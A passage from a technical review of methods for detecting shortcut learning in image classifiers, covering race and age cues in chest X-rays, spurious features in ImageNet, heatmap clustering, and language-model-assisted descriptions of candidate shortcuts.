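The networks still predicted race well after the researchers had filtered each image so heavily that the radiologists on the team could not tell it was an X-ray. In most cases, one ninth of the image was enough to predict race almost as well as the whole. The researchers found no body part, level of detail or recorded characteristic that explained the result.

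They did not rule out every indirect explanation. In one dataset, the AUC fell to 0.75 when they trained on data with an equal mix of diseases. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* describes a similar study of heart ultrasound videos. The models predicted race less accurately than age or sex and did poorly at other institutions. The researchers attribute what success the models had to known differences between the patient groups. X-rays may contain more information about race than ultrasound videos do, or the X-ray models may have used an unidentified combination of differences.

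For someone looking at examples, it makes little difference which explanation is right. Suppose that one direction in a network's representation separates two racial groups. The squared distance between two X-rays is then

$$d = d_{\text{other}} + \Delta^2,$$

where $\Delta$ is their difference in that direction and $d_{\text{other}}$ covers everything else. If $\Delta$ is large enough, all ten nearest neighbours will come from the same group as the query. With two groups of equal size, ten random images would do so only about once in 1,000 times, so an auditor with the patients' records would notice the pattern immediately. An auditor without them would see ten ordinary chest X-rays.

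Prototypes have the same problem. Most parts of the image carry information about race, so a prototype that responds to race might match best on a rib or a shoulder, and its picture would show a normal rib or shoulder. Showing more patches or drawing more accurate boxes wouldn't help, just as it wouldn't help with the compression in the bird photographs. Even the blur that Adebayo and colleagues planted is easier to spot, since a viewer can see it once someone points it out.

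Even if a classifier can extract race from a representation, neighbours may not be sorted by race, because a direction that clearly separates two groups can contribute little to a distance summed over hundreds of coordinates. *SHORTKIT-ML* (Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues, 2026) ran 13 automatic tests on chest X-ray representations from seven networks. Three of the tests always flagged a shortcut, even on artificial data that had none. Of the other ten, only three or four flagged race in the Stanford dataset CheXpert. A clustering method often flagged patient characteristics, but the geometric tests did not.

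### Varying how much a representation contains

Even if a model's representation contains information about race or age, its diagnosis may not depend on that information. Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, developed a way to test whether it does. They focused on age, a difficult case because age affects the risk of many diseases. They therefore defined a shortcut as an effect of the attribute that makes a model less fair without making it much more accurate.

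They first trained networks to detect effusion (fluid around the lungs) and measured how well a simple linear model could estimate age from the networks' representations. The average error was 11.9 years, compared with 13.6 years for guessing the mean age for everyone and 6.4 for a network trained to predict age, so the effusion networks had learned some information about age.

They then measured fairness by fitting one curve to show how the detection rate changes with age, and another for the false alarm rate. If the slopes are $\beta_1$ and $\beta_0$, the measure of unfairness is

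$$s = \frac{|\beta_1|+|\beta_0|}{2}.$$

A value of 0.01 means that performance changes by about 10.5% per decade of age, since $e^{0.01\times 10} = 1.105$.

The main step is to change how much age information the representation contains. The researchers added a second output that predicts age and trained the shared part of the network with the combined gradient

$$\nabla L_{\text{disease}} + \lambda\,\nabla L_{\text{age}}.$$

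A positive $\lambda$ makes the representation more informative about age, and a negative one makes it less informative. Training with 25 values of $\lambda$ and five random starting points for each gave 125 networks. If the networks with more age information are consistently less fair, that information is probably a cause of the unfairness.

The table shows the rank correlation between the two. A positive number means that networks with more information about the attribute were less fair.

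| Task | Attribute | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Effusion, original data | Age | 0.22 |
| Effusion, patients with it 11.2 years older on average | Age | 0.67 |
| Effusion, ages balanced | Age | −0.12 (not significant) |
| Enlarged heart | Race | 0.47 |
| Acne, in skin photographs | Age | 0.18 (not significant) |

The amount of age information in a network's representations was not enough to show whether the network used age as a shortcut. Brown and colleagues compared networks whose representations could be used to predict age with an average error of 8.5 to 9.5 years. Performance differed by 47% per decade of age when the training data linked age to effusion, but by only 1.6% when the ages were balanced. This is strong evidence that an attribute is not necessarily a shortcut just because a classifier can extract it.

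For the enlarged heart, some of the fairer networks were as accurate as the original, so depending on race had not made the original more accurate. The acne result is less clear. The model was much worse at recognising acne in older patients, and the researchers conclude that a shortcut was not the main reason. But the correlation of 0.18 is only slightly below the 0.22 they count as evidence of a shortcut for effusion.

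### Covering the lungs

Masking can reveal a shortcut even when nobody suspects a particular cue. If a network can still diagnose a lung disease when the lungs are hidden, it must be using something else in the image. Sourget and colleagues tested this on PadChest, a Spanish collection, using automatically generated outlines of the lungs. Networks trained on whole images had an AUC of 0.86 for effusion with the lungs blacked out, but 0.47 on the lungs alone, which is no better than guessing.

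These networks may have used the lungs despite the low score. Their AUC was 0.91 on a rectangle containing the lungs and the area between and around them, so the precise outline may have cut off evidence they used at the edges. The outline of a blacked-out lung also reveals its shape. The researchers therefore trained other networks on images with the whole rectangle removed. These still reached an AUC of at least 0.85 for effusion and 0.74 for pneumonia, so the rest of the image contains useful cues, but a network trained on whole images might not use them.

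A radiology resident with five years' experience looked at a small sample of the masked images. The resident found two of the 35 conditions present in images with the lungs covered. One was an enlarged heart, which was visible because only the lungs were covered. The networks were apparently using information that a trained reader either couldn't see or wouldn't consider relevant.

Masking can't detect a cue inside the region that doctors use. The researchers also trained networks to recognise glaucoma, an eye disease, from photographs of the retina. On images without the optic disc, where doctors look for signs of the disease, the networks scored 0.58 or lower, as a sound model should. But when the researchers enlarged the visible area around the disc for only one class of images, a network trained on discs alone separated the two classes perfectly. It probably used the disc's size, which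 isn't a sign of glaucoma by itself. Masking could miss a race shortcut for a similar reason, since Gichoya and colleagues found information about race both inside and outside the lungs.

### Comparing three models region by region

*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* introduces OSCAR, a method that looks for the parts of an image associated with a known attribute. It compares the model under audit ($T$) with one trained to predict the attribute ($A$) and one trained for the original task on balanced data ($B$). For each model, OSCAR uses a heatmap method to score the regions of every test image, ranks the regions within each image, and combines these into one ranking by taking each region's median rank across all images.

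Similar rankings for $T$ and $A$ might only mean that every model concentrates on the middle of the image. OSCAR therefore removes whatever the balanced model can explain. If $r$ is the correlation between two rankings, the result is

$$\rho_{TA\cdot B} = \frac{r_{TA}-r_{TB}\,r_{AB}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{TB}^2)(1-r_{AB}^2)}}.$$

Suppose that $r_{TB}$ and $r_{AB}$ are both 0.5. If $r_{TA}$ is 0.25, the balanced model explains all the similarity between the audited model and the attribute model, and the result is 0. If $r_{TA}$ is 0.8, the result is 0.73, so the two models share something that the balanced model doesn't explain.

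The researchers trained a network to detect effusion, using 4,975 X-rays of women with it, 4,975 of men without it, 25 of women without it and 25 of men with it. OSCAR gave a correlation of 0.90 to 0.92 for this network, which fell towards zero as they added more X-rays from the two smaller groups. A simple classifier could predict sex from the network's representation with an AUC of 0.92 for the biased network and 0.91 for the balanced one. This supports Brown and colleagues' finding that the presence of an attribute in a representation reveals little about whether the network uses it.

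Clark and colleagues' doubts about heatmaps apply here too, but comparing the three models should cancel out much of the effect of a prominent feature, since it should affect all three heatmaps. A bigger limitation is that OSCAR shows where the models overlap but not what they use there. In the chest X-rays, the overlap was spread over much of the image. The researchers suggest that the shadow of breast tissue might be partly responsible but can't confirm it. Reducing the influence of the highlighted regions also helped little. Accuracy for the worst-served group rose from 26% to 30% in one network and fell from 35% to 33% in another.

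### Several shortcuts in one dataset

OSCAR's single map can hide shortcuts that affect only some images. Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, make the three-way comparison for each image separately and then look for recurring patterns. They put the maps into a table $V$, with one row per image, and approximate it as

$$V \approx WH.$$

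Each row of $H$ is a typical pattern (there were usually eight), and $W$ records how strongly each image shows each pattern. For every pattern, the auditor sees the ten images that show it most strongly, along with their error rate and the mix of patients.

This brings examples back into the audit, with information that a plain row of neighbours lacks. In the chest X-rays, some patterns highlighted the breast shadow or areas below the lungs. All ten images for one pattern came from women, and all ten for another came from men. In photographs of faces, where the task was to recognise blond hair, nine of the ten images in one set showed men, and the model misclassified nine of the ten. These figures are not typical, because the researchers displayed the two patterns with the highest error rates for each model. In a fairer test on new images, the 20% that the patterns marked as riskiest contained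 well over 20% of the errors.

The evidence that the highlighted regions cause the errors is mixed. For one type of network trained on chest X-rays, accuracy differed by 36.9 percentage points between the groups with the highest and lowest accuracy. Weakening the shortcut regions inside the network and strengthening the task-related ones cut this gap by 12.8 points and raised overall accuracy by 3.2. For another type, the same change had almost no effect on the gap. Covering the shortcut regions in the images narrowed this second network's gap by 5.9 points, but covering random regions narrowed it by 5.7.

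### What the audits require

| Audit | What the auditor needs | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbours or prototypes | Access to representations, or a prototype network; someone to read the examples | Cues that people can't see or don't recognise |
| Comparison of groups | A label for the cue on each test image | Cues that nobody has labelled; the cause of a gap |
| Shortcut testing | Attribute labels and many training runs (125 for effusion) | Other attributes; where the cue is |
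| Masking | An outline of the medically relevant region | Cues inside that region |
| OSCAR and shortcut groups | Attribute labels, two extra models, heatmaps, roughly aligned images | Cues unrelated to the chosen attribute; what the highlighted regions contain |

Labels are often the largest expense. Cheplygina and colleagues (2023), in *Augmenting Chest X-ray Datasets with Non-Expert Annotations*, had people without medical training label the tubes in 3,709 pneumothorax images, and checked the quality of the labels using 1,592 images labelled by a radiologist. Automatic labelling takes less work but introduces errors. The drain classifier in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) had an AUC of 0.84 on a test of just 60 images, so the researchers kept only its most confident predictions. Pedersen and colleagues looked at five images from their own study and found drains in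 three that a program had labelled as having none.

*Beyond Metadata* (2026) points out that clinically important failures don't always match the information developers have. Clustering representations is one way to avoid relying on that information, and it did separate the patients with drains from those without. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) argues that training encourages networks to discard irrelevant details of how an image was made, so clusters may not reflect those details. This is less of a problem for finding shortcuts, because a network can't base its predictions on a cue it has discarded.

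## ImageNet and the limits of looking at examples by hand

Most audits of chest X-rays start from an attribute someone has already thought of, such as a chest drain or the patient's age. ImageNet has no such starting point. It contains about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes, and every class could have its own shortcuts. Several teams have therefore searched it by looking at examples of what a network responds to and deciding which of those features should not affect its predictions.

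### Crowdworkers judge 1,160 units

Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient ImageNet*, asked crowdworkers to judge top-activating images. They studied the last layer before the output of a robust network, which is a network trained to resist small, deliberate changes to its images. Units in such networks tend to respond to things that people can recognise. The layer has 2,048 units, too many to inspect for every class, so the researchers calculated how much unit $j$ contributes to class $i$ on average:

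$$\text{importance}_{ij} = \bar r_j(i)\,w_{ij}.$$

Here $\bar r_j(i)$ is the unit's average activation on training images that the network assigns to the class, and $w_{ij}$ is the unit's weight for that class. They kept the five most important units per class. An earlier method picked units linked to the network's mistakes, so it could miss a shortcut that works on every training image and therefore causes no mistakes.

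The study covered 232 classes on which two networks did especially well or badly. For each unit, workers saw the five images that activated it most, along with heatmaps and altered versions that exaggerated whatever the unit detects. They also saw a definition of the class and three ordinary photographs of it. They decided whether the highlighted area was part of the main object, a separate object or the background, and had to give a reason. Five workers judged each unit, and it counted as spurious if most chose a separate object or the background.

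The workers judged 160 of the 1,160 units, from 93 classes, to be spurious. For example, one unit for plates responded to food. All five units were spurious for space bars, miniskirts and seat belts. Spurious units were more common in fourth and fifth place than higher up, so a longer list would probably have revealed more.

Five judgements per unit make 5,800 in total. The paper also reports that 205 workers completed an average of 5.66 tasks each, but that makes only 1,160, so the average is probably wrong. Workers received 10 cents per task and earned about $8 an hour, which implies 45 seconds per judgement and about 73 hours in total.

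In a second study, the researchers checked whether five images were enough to identify what a spurious unit responds to. They took the 65 images in the class that activated the unit most, about 5% of the class, and asked workers to compare the top five with the bottom five. For 152 of the 160 units (95%), most workers said the heatmaps highlighted the same thing in both sets. This supports judging a unit from only a few images, but it doesn't measure how well people agree on what is spurious.

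That judgement depends heavily on the question workers are asked. In an early trial, Singla and Feizi defined a spurious feature as one that could be removed without changing the label. Workers then called a dog's limbs spurious, because a dog without limbs is still recognisable. In the final version, Singla and Feizi asked only whether the feature was part of the object.

To test whether ordinary networks used the same features, the researchers added noise $z$ to an image $x$ in the areas marked by a mask $m$:

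$$x' = x + \sigma\,(z \odot m).$$

People can still easily recognise a picture with noise of $\sigma = 0.25$. A standard network was 95.4% accurate on drakes. Noise on any spurious area, such as the water, lowered this by at least 41.5 percentage points, while noise on parts of the bird lowered it by at most 4.6. Across all classes, four standard networks lost about as much accuracy from noise on spurious areas as from noise on the objects. But some spurious features hardly affected accuracy. Noise on the one that ranked first for bullet trains lowered it by only 1.5 points.

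### One researcher searches all 1,000 classes

A network that uses a bird feeder as extra evidence for a hummingbird may do no harm if it still predicts the class only when the bird is present. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues, 2022) therefore looks for harmful features, which it defines as cues that make the network predict a class even when the object is absent.

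They also changed what the reader looks at. The most important single units for a class often respond to very similar images, so a reader may see five rows of hummingbirds and never see the feeder. Neuhaus and colleagues used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the images of a class differ most from each other. Let $\psi(x)$ list how much each unit adds to the class score for image $x$, and let $\bar\psi$ be its average over the class. If the directions are $v_1, v_2, \dots$, the score is

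$$f(x) = \text{constant} + \sum_l \alpha_l(x), \qquad \alpha_l(x) = \langle \mathbf 1, v_l\rangle\,\langle \psi(x)-\bar\psi,\, v_l\rangle,$$

where $\mathbf 1$ is a vector of ones. Each component's contribution $\alpha_l(x)$ is an exact share of the score, so the images at the top of a row are those in which the component adds most to the prediction.

For each of the 128 components with the most variation, the researchers started with a plain grey image and altered it to make $\alpha_l$ as large as possible. They kept the ten components whose generated images the network most confidently assigned to the class. If a generated image shows a feeder without a bird and the network confidently classifies it as a hummingbird, the feeder alone is probably enough to produce that classification.

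A machine-learning researcher then looked at the generated image and the five top training images for each component, all with heatmaps. The researcher marked a component as spurious only if the generated image mainly showed something other than the class, all five training images contained that thing, and the heatmaps lay mostly off the class object. A second person checked the 337 marked components and removed 15.

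| | Singla and Feizi | Neuhaus and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Classes searched | 232 | 1,000 |
| Rows of examples per class | 5 | 10 |
| Readers | Five crowdworkers per row | One researcher, then a second for the rows marked spurious |
| Judgements | 5,800 | 10,337 |
| Time | About 45 seconds per judgement | About 45 seconds per class, 13 hours in all |
| Spurious features | 160 in 93 classes | 322 in 233 classes |

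The two readers agreed on 96% of the marked components, so the first reader raised few false alarms. The number of shortcuts that reader missed is unknown because nobody checked the other 9,663 components.

To confirm the findings, Neuhaus and colleagues searched another collection of 9 million photographs for images that contained a cue but not the object. They chose 100 of the features and collected 75 images for each, and two people had to agree that the object was missing. The test set, Spurious ImageNet, includes feeders without hummingbirds, graffiti without freight cars and eucalyptus without koalas. Four different networks classified a picture of bees on a feeder as a hummingbird, even though ImageNet has a class for bees.

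The researchers used AUC to measure how well a network's estimated probability for a class separates photographs of that class from these images. A network that ignores the cues should have an AUC of 1. Networks trained only on ImageNet's 1,000 classes scored between 0.63 and 0.88. One network's AUC rose from 0.850 to 0.917 when it was trained first on a larger version of ImageNet, in which flags, bird feeders and eucalyptus are separate classes.

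This is much stronger evidence than a row of examples, because the cue appears in real photographs without the object. But the researchers included only images that at least two of four networks had misclassified, so the scores can't show how often a feeder causes a network to misclassify an image in ordinary use.

The two searches found different spurious features. Singla and Feizi had reported none in 46 of the 100 classes in Spurious ImageNet. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022) later set out to expand their dataset, and Neuhaus and colleagues give its new total as 630 spurious features in 357 classes, about twice as many as they found themselves. Neuhaus and colleagues used stricter criteria and a different network, so the higher count doesn't mean the other search was better. But the gaps show that neither list is complete.

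### Horses, copyright tags and clustered heatmaps

Auditors can reduce the number of heatmaps they have to read by grouping them first, as Pahde and colleagues did with skin photographs. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues developed this approach in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019), using PASCAL VOC 2007, a set of 9,963 photographs in 20 classes. They compared a neural network with an older type of classifier. The older classifier recognised horses about as well as other good models of the time, but its heatmaps were brightest on a copyright tag in the corner of the picture.

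About a fifth of the horse photographs have such a tag. When the researchers cut it out, the classifier's confidence that the image showed a horse fell sharply, while the neural network's prediction hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the classifier's prediction changed from car to horse.

A random sample of ten horse photographs would include at least one tag 89% of the time, yet Lapuschkin and colleagues report that the tag had gone unnoticed. People browsing horse photographs have little reason to read small text unless a heatmap highlights it.

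Their method, spectral relevance analysis, looks for such patterns across a whole class. It computes a heatmap for every image, shrinks all the heatmaps to the same size and links each one to those most similar to it. If $A$ is the table of links and $D$ contains the total for each heatmap, the method calculates the eigenvalues of

$$L = I - D^{-1/2} A D^{-1/2}.$$

If the heatmaps form four groups with no links between them, exactly four eigenvalues are zero. Real groups have a few links between them, so the researchers look for several small eigenvalues followed by a jump.

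For the older classifier, this produced four groups of horse photographs. The classifier relied on the horse and rider in one group, on hurdles and other riding equipment in another, and on the tag in the other two, one of upright pictures and one of wide ones. A person could understand the classifier's behaviour from a handful of images per group.

The method also revealed a shortcut that the researchers had missed when they looked through heatmaps for all 20 classes. The neural network needed square pictures, so they had padded the edges of any that weren't square. Around aeroplanes, this padding was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it to recognise them. Changing the padding strongly affected the predictions.

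### Ranking classes by how suspicious they look

On ImageNet, someone would have to inspect 1,000 lists of eigenvalues. Anders, Weber and colleagues (2019), in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, automated this step with a score that is high when the groups of heatmaps in a class are compact and far apart. It compares the distance between groups with the spread inside them:

$$S_b=\sum_k \lVert\mu_k-\mu\rVert^2,\qquad S_w=\sum_k\sum_{i\in k}\lVert x_i-\mu_k\rVert^2.$$

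Here $x_i$ is the position of heatmap $i$ after the grouping step, $\mu_k$ is the centre of group $k$ and $\mu$ is the overall mean. These are simplified versions of the quantities in the paper, which also averages the score over different numbers of groups.

The researchers compared the ranking with their own inspection of 103 classes: the top 20, the bottom 20 and 63 chosen at random. Among the top 20, a high score was a good sign that a class contained a suspicious cue. In the other two sets, the score barely separated suspicious classes from clean ones, and some of the lowest-scoring classes had suspicious cues. The ranking can therefore help people choose which classes to inspect first, but a low score doesn't justify skipping a class.

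The groups revealed watermarks on cartons and garbage trucks, mannequin heads above stoles, and a grey border around some mountain bikes. But some of the most distinct groups were harmless. For swimming trunks, the two most distinct groups showed ordinary trunks, and only the third showed men's bare chests.

Anders and colleagues then added several of the suspected cues to every test image. Chinese characters copied from the carton photographs caused a clear drop in accuracy, but the garbage truck watermark had only a slight effect. Kauffmann and colleagues later found that a similar logo misled CLIP but hardly affected three other networks. When heatmaps form a distinct group, an intervention test is therefore still needed to check how much the cue affects a model's predictions.

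Different methods can also find different cues in the same class. Neuhaus and colleagues found that forest was a spurious feature for mountain bikes, but they did not report the grey border. They used a different network, so each team may have found a cue that mattered more to its own network.

The same idea works for text. Ebert, Jakobovits and Filippova (2023), in *Understanding Text Classification Data and Models Using Aggregated Input Salience*, took 2,500 film reviews that a BERT model had classified as negative and grouped them by the words that mattered most to the model. The top words in one of the five groups were mostly numbers, which pointed to star ratings, a shortcut other researchers had already identified. Ratings appeared in 98% of the reviews in this group, which contained half of all the reviews with ratings. When Ebert and colleagues instead grouped the reviews by the model's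 final representation, ratings appeared in at most 12% of the reviews in any group. Someone looking at nearest neighbours in that representation might therefore have missed the shortcut, because the neighbours could be similar in other ways.

### Typical predictions as prototypes

In *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary*, Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues group predictions by the concepts the network used. Each prototype stands for a typical way of reaching a prediction, rather than for part of an image as in ProtoPNet. The method also works on an existing network.

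For each training image, the method calculates how much every unit in a layer contributed to the prediction and stores these numbers in a vector $\nu$. It treats each unit as a concept and describes the vectors for class $k$ as a mixture of bell-shaped clusters:

$$p_k(\nu) = \sum_i \lambda_i\,\mathcal N(\nu;\,\mu_i,\Sigma_i).$$

Each cluster has a centre $\mu_i$, a shape $\Sigma_i$ and a share $\lambda_i$ of the class. The centre is the prototype, illustrated by the training image closest to it. For a new image, the difference $\nu-\mu_i$ shows which concepts the network used more or less than usual. For instance, a flamingo photographed in dim light might score normally for feathers but low for the colour red.

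In ImageNet, the prototypes showed cats in cartons and buckets, dogs with tennis balls, and white wolves behind fences. They also showed mislabeled images, such as tigers in the class "tiger cat" and buses in the class "passenger car", which is meant for railway carriages. Dreyer and colleagues describe the correlations as shortcuts the network uses. The relevance scores support this, but testing the network on photographs of empty cartons would be more direct.

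Because these prototypes show what is normal for a class, they should reveal common shortcuts well, such as the noise that Pahde and colleagues' search for outliers missed. A rare cue is less likely to get its own cluster unless the auditor allows many clusters, which again means more to read.

Some methods don't start with a person looking at examples. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (Kang, Anzaku and colleagues, 2026) studies networks that divide a picture into 196 patches and can process it with any of them missing. The researchers removed one patch at a time and recorded how far the network's confidence fell. They then divided the average drop for patches outside the object's bounding box by the average for patches inside it. A ratio above 1 means the surroundings mattered more than the object. For many images in some ImageNet classes, the network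 relied strongly on watermarks or backgrounds. The method requires a box around every object, and it can't detect a watermark printed across the object.

### Neighbours as an aid to checking predictions

Even after narrowing the search, a person still has to learn something from the examples. *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) compared nearest neighbours with heatmaps in a study of 320 people without special training. Participants saw a photograph, the network's label and its confidence, and decided whether the label was correct. Most also saw one type of explanation. The photographs came either from all of ImageNet or only from its 120 dog breeds.

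| Explanation | Accuracy on ImageNet | Accuracy on dogs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM heatmap | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation heatmap | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Heatmap of the most prominent object, whatever the network used | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three nearest neighbours | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On ImageNet, people were most accurate with neighbours. In a smaller test, 11 machine-learning experts also did better with neighbours (76.7%) than with Grad-CAM (68.0%). On dog photographs, however, people were less accurate with neighbours than with no explanation. These figures weight difficult photographs heavily, including some the researchers had altered to fool the network. On unaltered dog photographs in their usual mix of easy and hard cases, people were most accurate with neighbours, at 82.9%.

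The participants were checking whether a label was right, which is a different task from finding a shortcut. Suppose the network correctly labels a hummingbird at a feeder, and all three neighbours also show hummingbirds at feeders. The neighbours make it easier for the participant to accept the label, which is the right decision. Someone looking for shortcuts should notice the feeders and ask how the network would label a feeder without a bird.

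The study also drew all the neighbours from the predicted class, so feeders in all three would be weak evidence of a shortcut. A picture of an empty feeder labelled "hummingbird" would be more revealing, because without a bird, the feeder is the obvious thing the images share, but an auditor would first have to find one. The 200-person study with planted shortcuts was closer to a real audit, and there influential examples did not help people tell good models from bad ones.

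### How long the reading takes

Suppose a network has ten prototypes for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes and an auditor looks at ten images for each prototype. That makes 100,000 images. At five seconds each, this takes

$$\frac{100{,}000 \times 5}{3{,}600} \approx 139 \text{ hours},$$

or about three and a half working weeks. A second reader doubles it, and so does a second network. Reading all 1.3 million training images at the same speed would take about 1,800 hours, close to a year of full-time work.

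Neuhaus and colleagues needed only 13 hours because they showed half as many photographs and their reviewer worked much faster. The reviewer saw ten generated images and 50 photographs per class in 45 seconds, less than a second per picture, not counting the heatmaps. That is enough time to notice five feeders in a row, but probably not a small mark in the corner of each picture.

The alternative is to look at random images, which is inefficient for rare cues. If a cue appears in a share $p$ of images, the chance of seeing it at least once in $n$ random images is $1-(1-p)^n$. For a cue in 0.5% of images and a 95% chance,

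$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.995} \approx 597.6,$$

so the auditor needs 598 images, or 50 minutes of reading. Doing this separately for 1,000 classes would take about 830 hours. An ImageNet class has only about 1,300 images, so slightly fewer are enough if the auditor never looks at the same one twice, but the number is still roughly 450 to 510.

Seeing a cue once is rarely enough to recognise a pattern, and a 95% chance of seeing it at least three times requires about 1,260 images. An auditor who notices the cue only half the times it appears needs 1,197 images for a 95% chance of noticing it even once.

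Example-based explanations can save the most work when a cue is rare. In a class of 1,300 images, a cue present in 0.5% of them appears in only six or seven, and a component that responds only to the cue could put five of those in a single row. But a cue this rare adds little variation to its class, so it could easily fall outside the 128 components that Neuhaus and colleagues considered. The feeder, by comparison, was visible in 15% of the hummingbird photographs and partly visible in another 15%.

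### Tired readers, unfamiliar objects and plausible cues

Only about 3% of the components in that search were spurious. After judging dozens of rows harmless, a reader may start to expect the same of the next one, and will probably miss more spurious components as the hours pass. A second reader who checks only the marked rows won't see the ones the first reader missed. It would help to also give both readers a random sample of unmarked rows, or to plant a few known shortcuts among them and count how many each reader finds. Using a language model for the first reading would avoid the fatigue, but someone would still have to decide which features are irrelevant.

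That decision is easier for familiar objects. Anyone can see that graffiti isn't part of a freight car. It is harder when people know less about the subject, as the results for dogs show. When the network had mistaken one breed for another, the neighbours often showed an almost identical dog, and participants tended to accept the wrong label. Someone who can't tell two breeds apart also can't judge whether a network is using the shape of the ears or something irrelevant. Singla and Feizi gave their workers definitions and links to Wikipedia, which is enough to identify a spider's legs but not to interpret a medical scan.

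Some cues look suspicious but are a legitimate part of the task. Anders and colleagues treated the cutting pattern on jigsaw puzzles as an artefact, and accuracy fell sharply when they added it to other photographs. But they also note that in many of the puzzle photographs, the pattern is the only sign of the class.

Other cues look legitimate but can still do harm. Koalas live among eucalyptus leaves and drakes swim on water, so a reader may see nothing wrong with a row of images showing leaves or ponds. People use such context too, and in some ImageNet classes networks have to, because cropping often removes the hockey puck or the balance beam from the test photographs. Whether the leaves are a harmful shortcut depends on what the network does when the koala is missing, and the koala class has no photographs without koalas.

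## Language models that describe the examples

Reviewing examples by hand is slow, so several teams now use models for the first review. A program collects examples, or parts of them, that the audited model groups together. A vision-language or audio-language model describes each one, and a language model merges the descriptions into a short list of candidate cues. A person then decides which candidates are irrelevant to the task and worth testing.

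### Tiles that set one cluster apart

Kuhn, Sadiya and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Unsupervised Shortcut Learning Detection and Mitigation in Transformers*, built such a system for vision transformers, which divide an image into small square tiles. They trained a transformer on each of three tasks with a known shortcut. In the skin photographs, coloured patches appeared beside 1,000 of 2,000 benign lesions but 10 of 2,000 malignant ones. In the knee X-rays, they added a letter marker to 50% of the healthy knees and 2.5% of the arthritic ones. The third task was to distinguish cartons from storage chests in ImageNet, where many of the carton images have the Chinese watermark.

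The system sorts the images into two clusters by their representations and takes the 20 images closest to the centre of each. It then looks for tiles that are unlike anything in the other cluster. If $K(p)$ is the network's representation of tile $p$, and $C$ is the set of tiles from the other cluster, the score is

$$P(p)=\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{q\in C}\lVert K(p)-K(q)\rVert.$$

The 200 tiles with the highest scores become the cluster's prototypes. LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images, describes each tile in a few words. A language model then takes these descriptions and identifies the most likely shortcut in one sentence. All three language models tested identified the same shortcuts: blue or yellow circles for the skin photographs, letters and numbers for the knees, and Chinese or Asian-looking characters for the cartons.

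To remove the shortcut, the system compares every tile of a new image with the prototypes and deletes the tiles that match. The researchers then retrain the last layer on the images without those tiles. The whole process took about two minutes on a laptop. In the table, the worst group is the one where the cue points to the wrong class, such as malignant lesions with a coloured patch.

| Task | Accuracy in the worst group, before | After | Images with the cue that lost a tile | Images without the cue that lost a tile |
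|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | 51.7% | 74.7% | 89.6% | 5.0% |
| Knee X-rays | 37.3% | 81.7% | 100% | 0% |
| Cartons | 69.0% | 87.0% | 86.0% | 8.5% |

The last two columns measure hits and false alarms, but only for the removal step. An image counts as a hit if it loses a single tile, even if most of the cue remains.

The naming step had no such test. The language models were prompted to pick the most significant potential shortcut, without the option of answering "none", so they named one even for clusters that had no shortcut. Some of these answers were obviously harmless, such as the presence of skin in a skin photograph, but an auditor would have to investigate others, such as "prominent shadows or contrasts" in the knee X-rays.

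Kuhn and colleagues also asked 50 people to read three of these answers for each dataset, without seeing any images, and choose the one most likely to describe a shortcut. They were right 91.2% of the time. Guessing would have been right 51.3% of the time, because more than one answer was often correct. The researchers had checked that the right cue was among the three answers, and they used only text from the cluster with the shortcut. People can evidently recognise a shortcut in a list that contains one, but the study doesn't show how they would respond to a list without one.

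### Starting from 20,000 words

*Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* reverses the order and starts with words. CLIP scores how well each image in a collection matches each of up to 20,000 English words and medical terms. For every word $k$, a linear model learns to predict these scores from the audited model's internal activations $a_i$, which gives a direction $v_k$ that stands for the word. The importance of the word is the average effect of a small step in that direction on the model's answer:

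$$\psi_k=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\nabla S(a_i)\cdot v_k,$$

where $S$ is the log-probability of an answer such as "malignant" and $N$ is the number of images. A person then looks at the images that match the top words best. Testing 20,000 words took only eight seconds longer than testing 500.

The researchers tested the method on pictures of simple shapes, where they could measure how much each feature affected the model's answers. They trained the model OpenFlamingo on eight pairs of features, such as red and green or square and circle. The scores followed the measured effects for six pairs but not for the two that involved position (left or right, top or bottom).

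In a harder test, a feature counted against an answer during training but tended to appear with it in the audit images. This could easily happen if an auditor uses X-rays from a different hospital. The method got the direction of the feature's effect right 92% of the time, compared with 18% for a simpler method that only correlates CLIP's scores with the model's answers.

The choice of words made the benchmark somewhat easier. The words the researchers expected had no significant effect for two pairs, empty or filled shapes and striped or solid ones, so they took "loops", "spots", "bars" and "cube" from the top of the list instead. They could tell that these words were right because they had drawn the shapes.

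For photographs of skin lesions, the words that raised the probability of "malignant" included "tattoo" and "purpura", the medical term for purple spots caused by bleeding under the skin. The matching images showed blue or purple ink, which doctors use to mark a lesion for biopsy. A doctor who read only the list of words could have mistaken "purpura" for a real sign of disease.

The ranking also suggested that the ink affected the model's answers for dark skin whether or not the prompt included labelled examples, but for light skin only when it didn't. The researchers added four purple dots to computer-generated pictures of skin, and the model's answers changed as predicted. This is good evidence of a shortcut, because the pictures differed only in the dots.

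Other top words led the researchers to another possible shortcut. "Collar", "neck" and "teeth" matched pictures of faces, and "hair" matched scalps. In a second test with generated pictures, face and scalp backgrounds both lowered the model's probability of "malignant". The researchers conclude that the model rates identical lesions as less dangerous on a face or scalp, but their generated skin contained no lesions, so they tested only the effect of the background.

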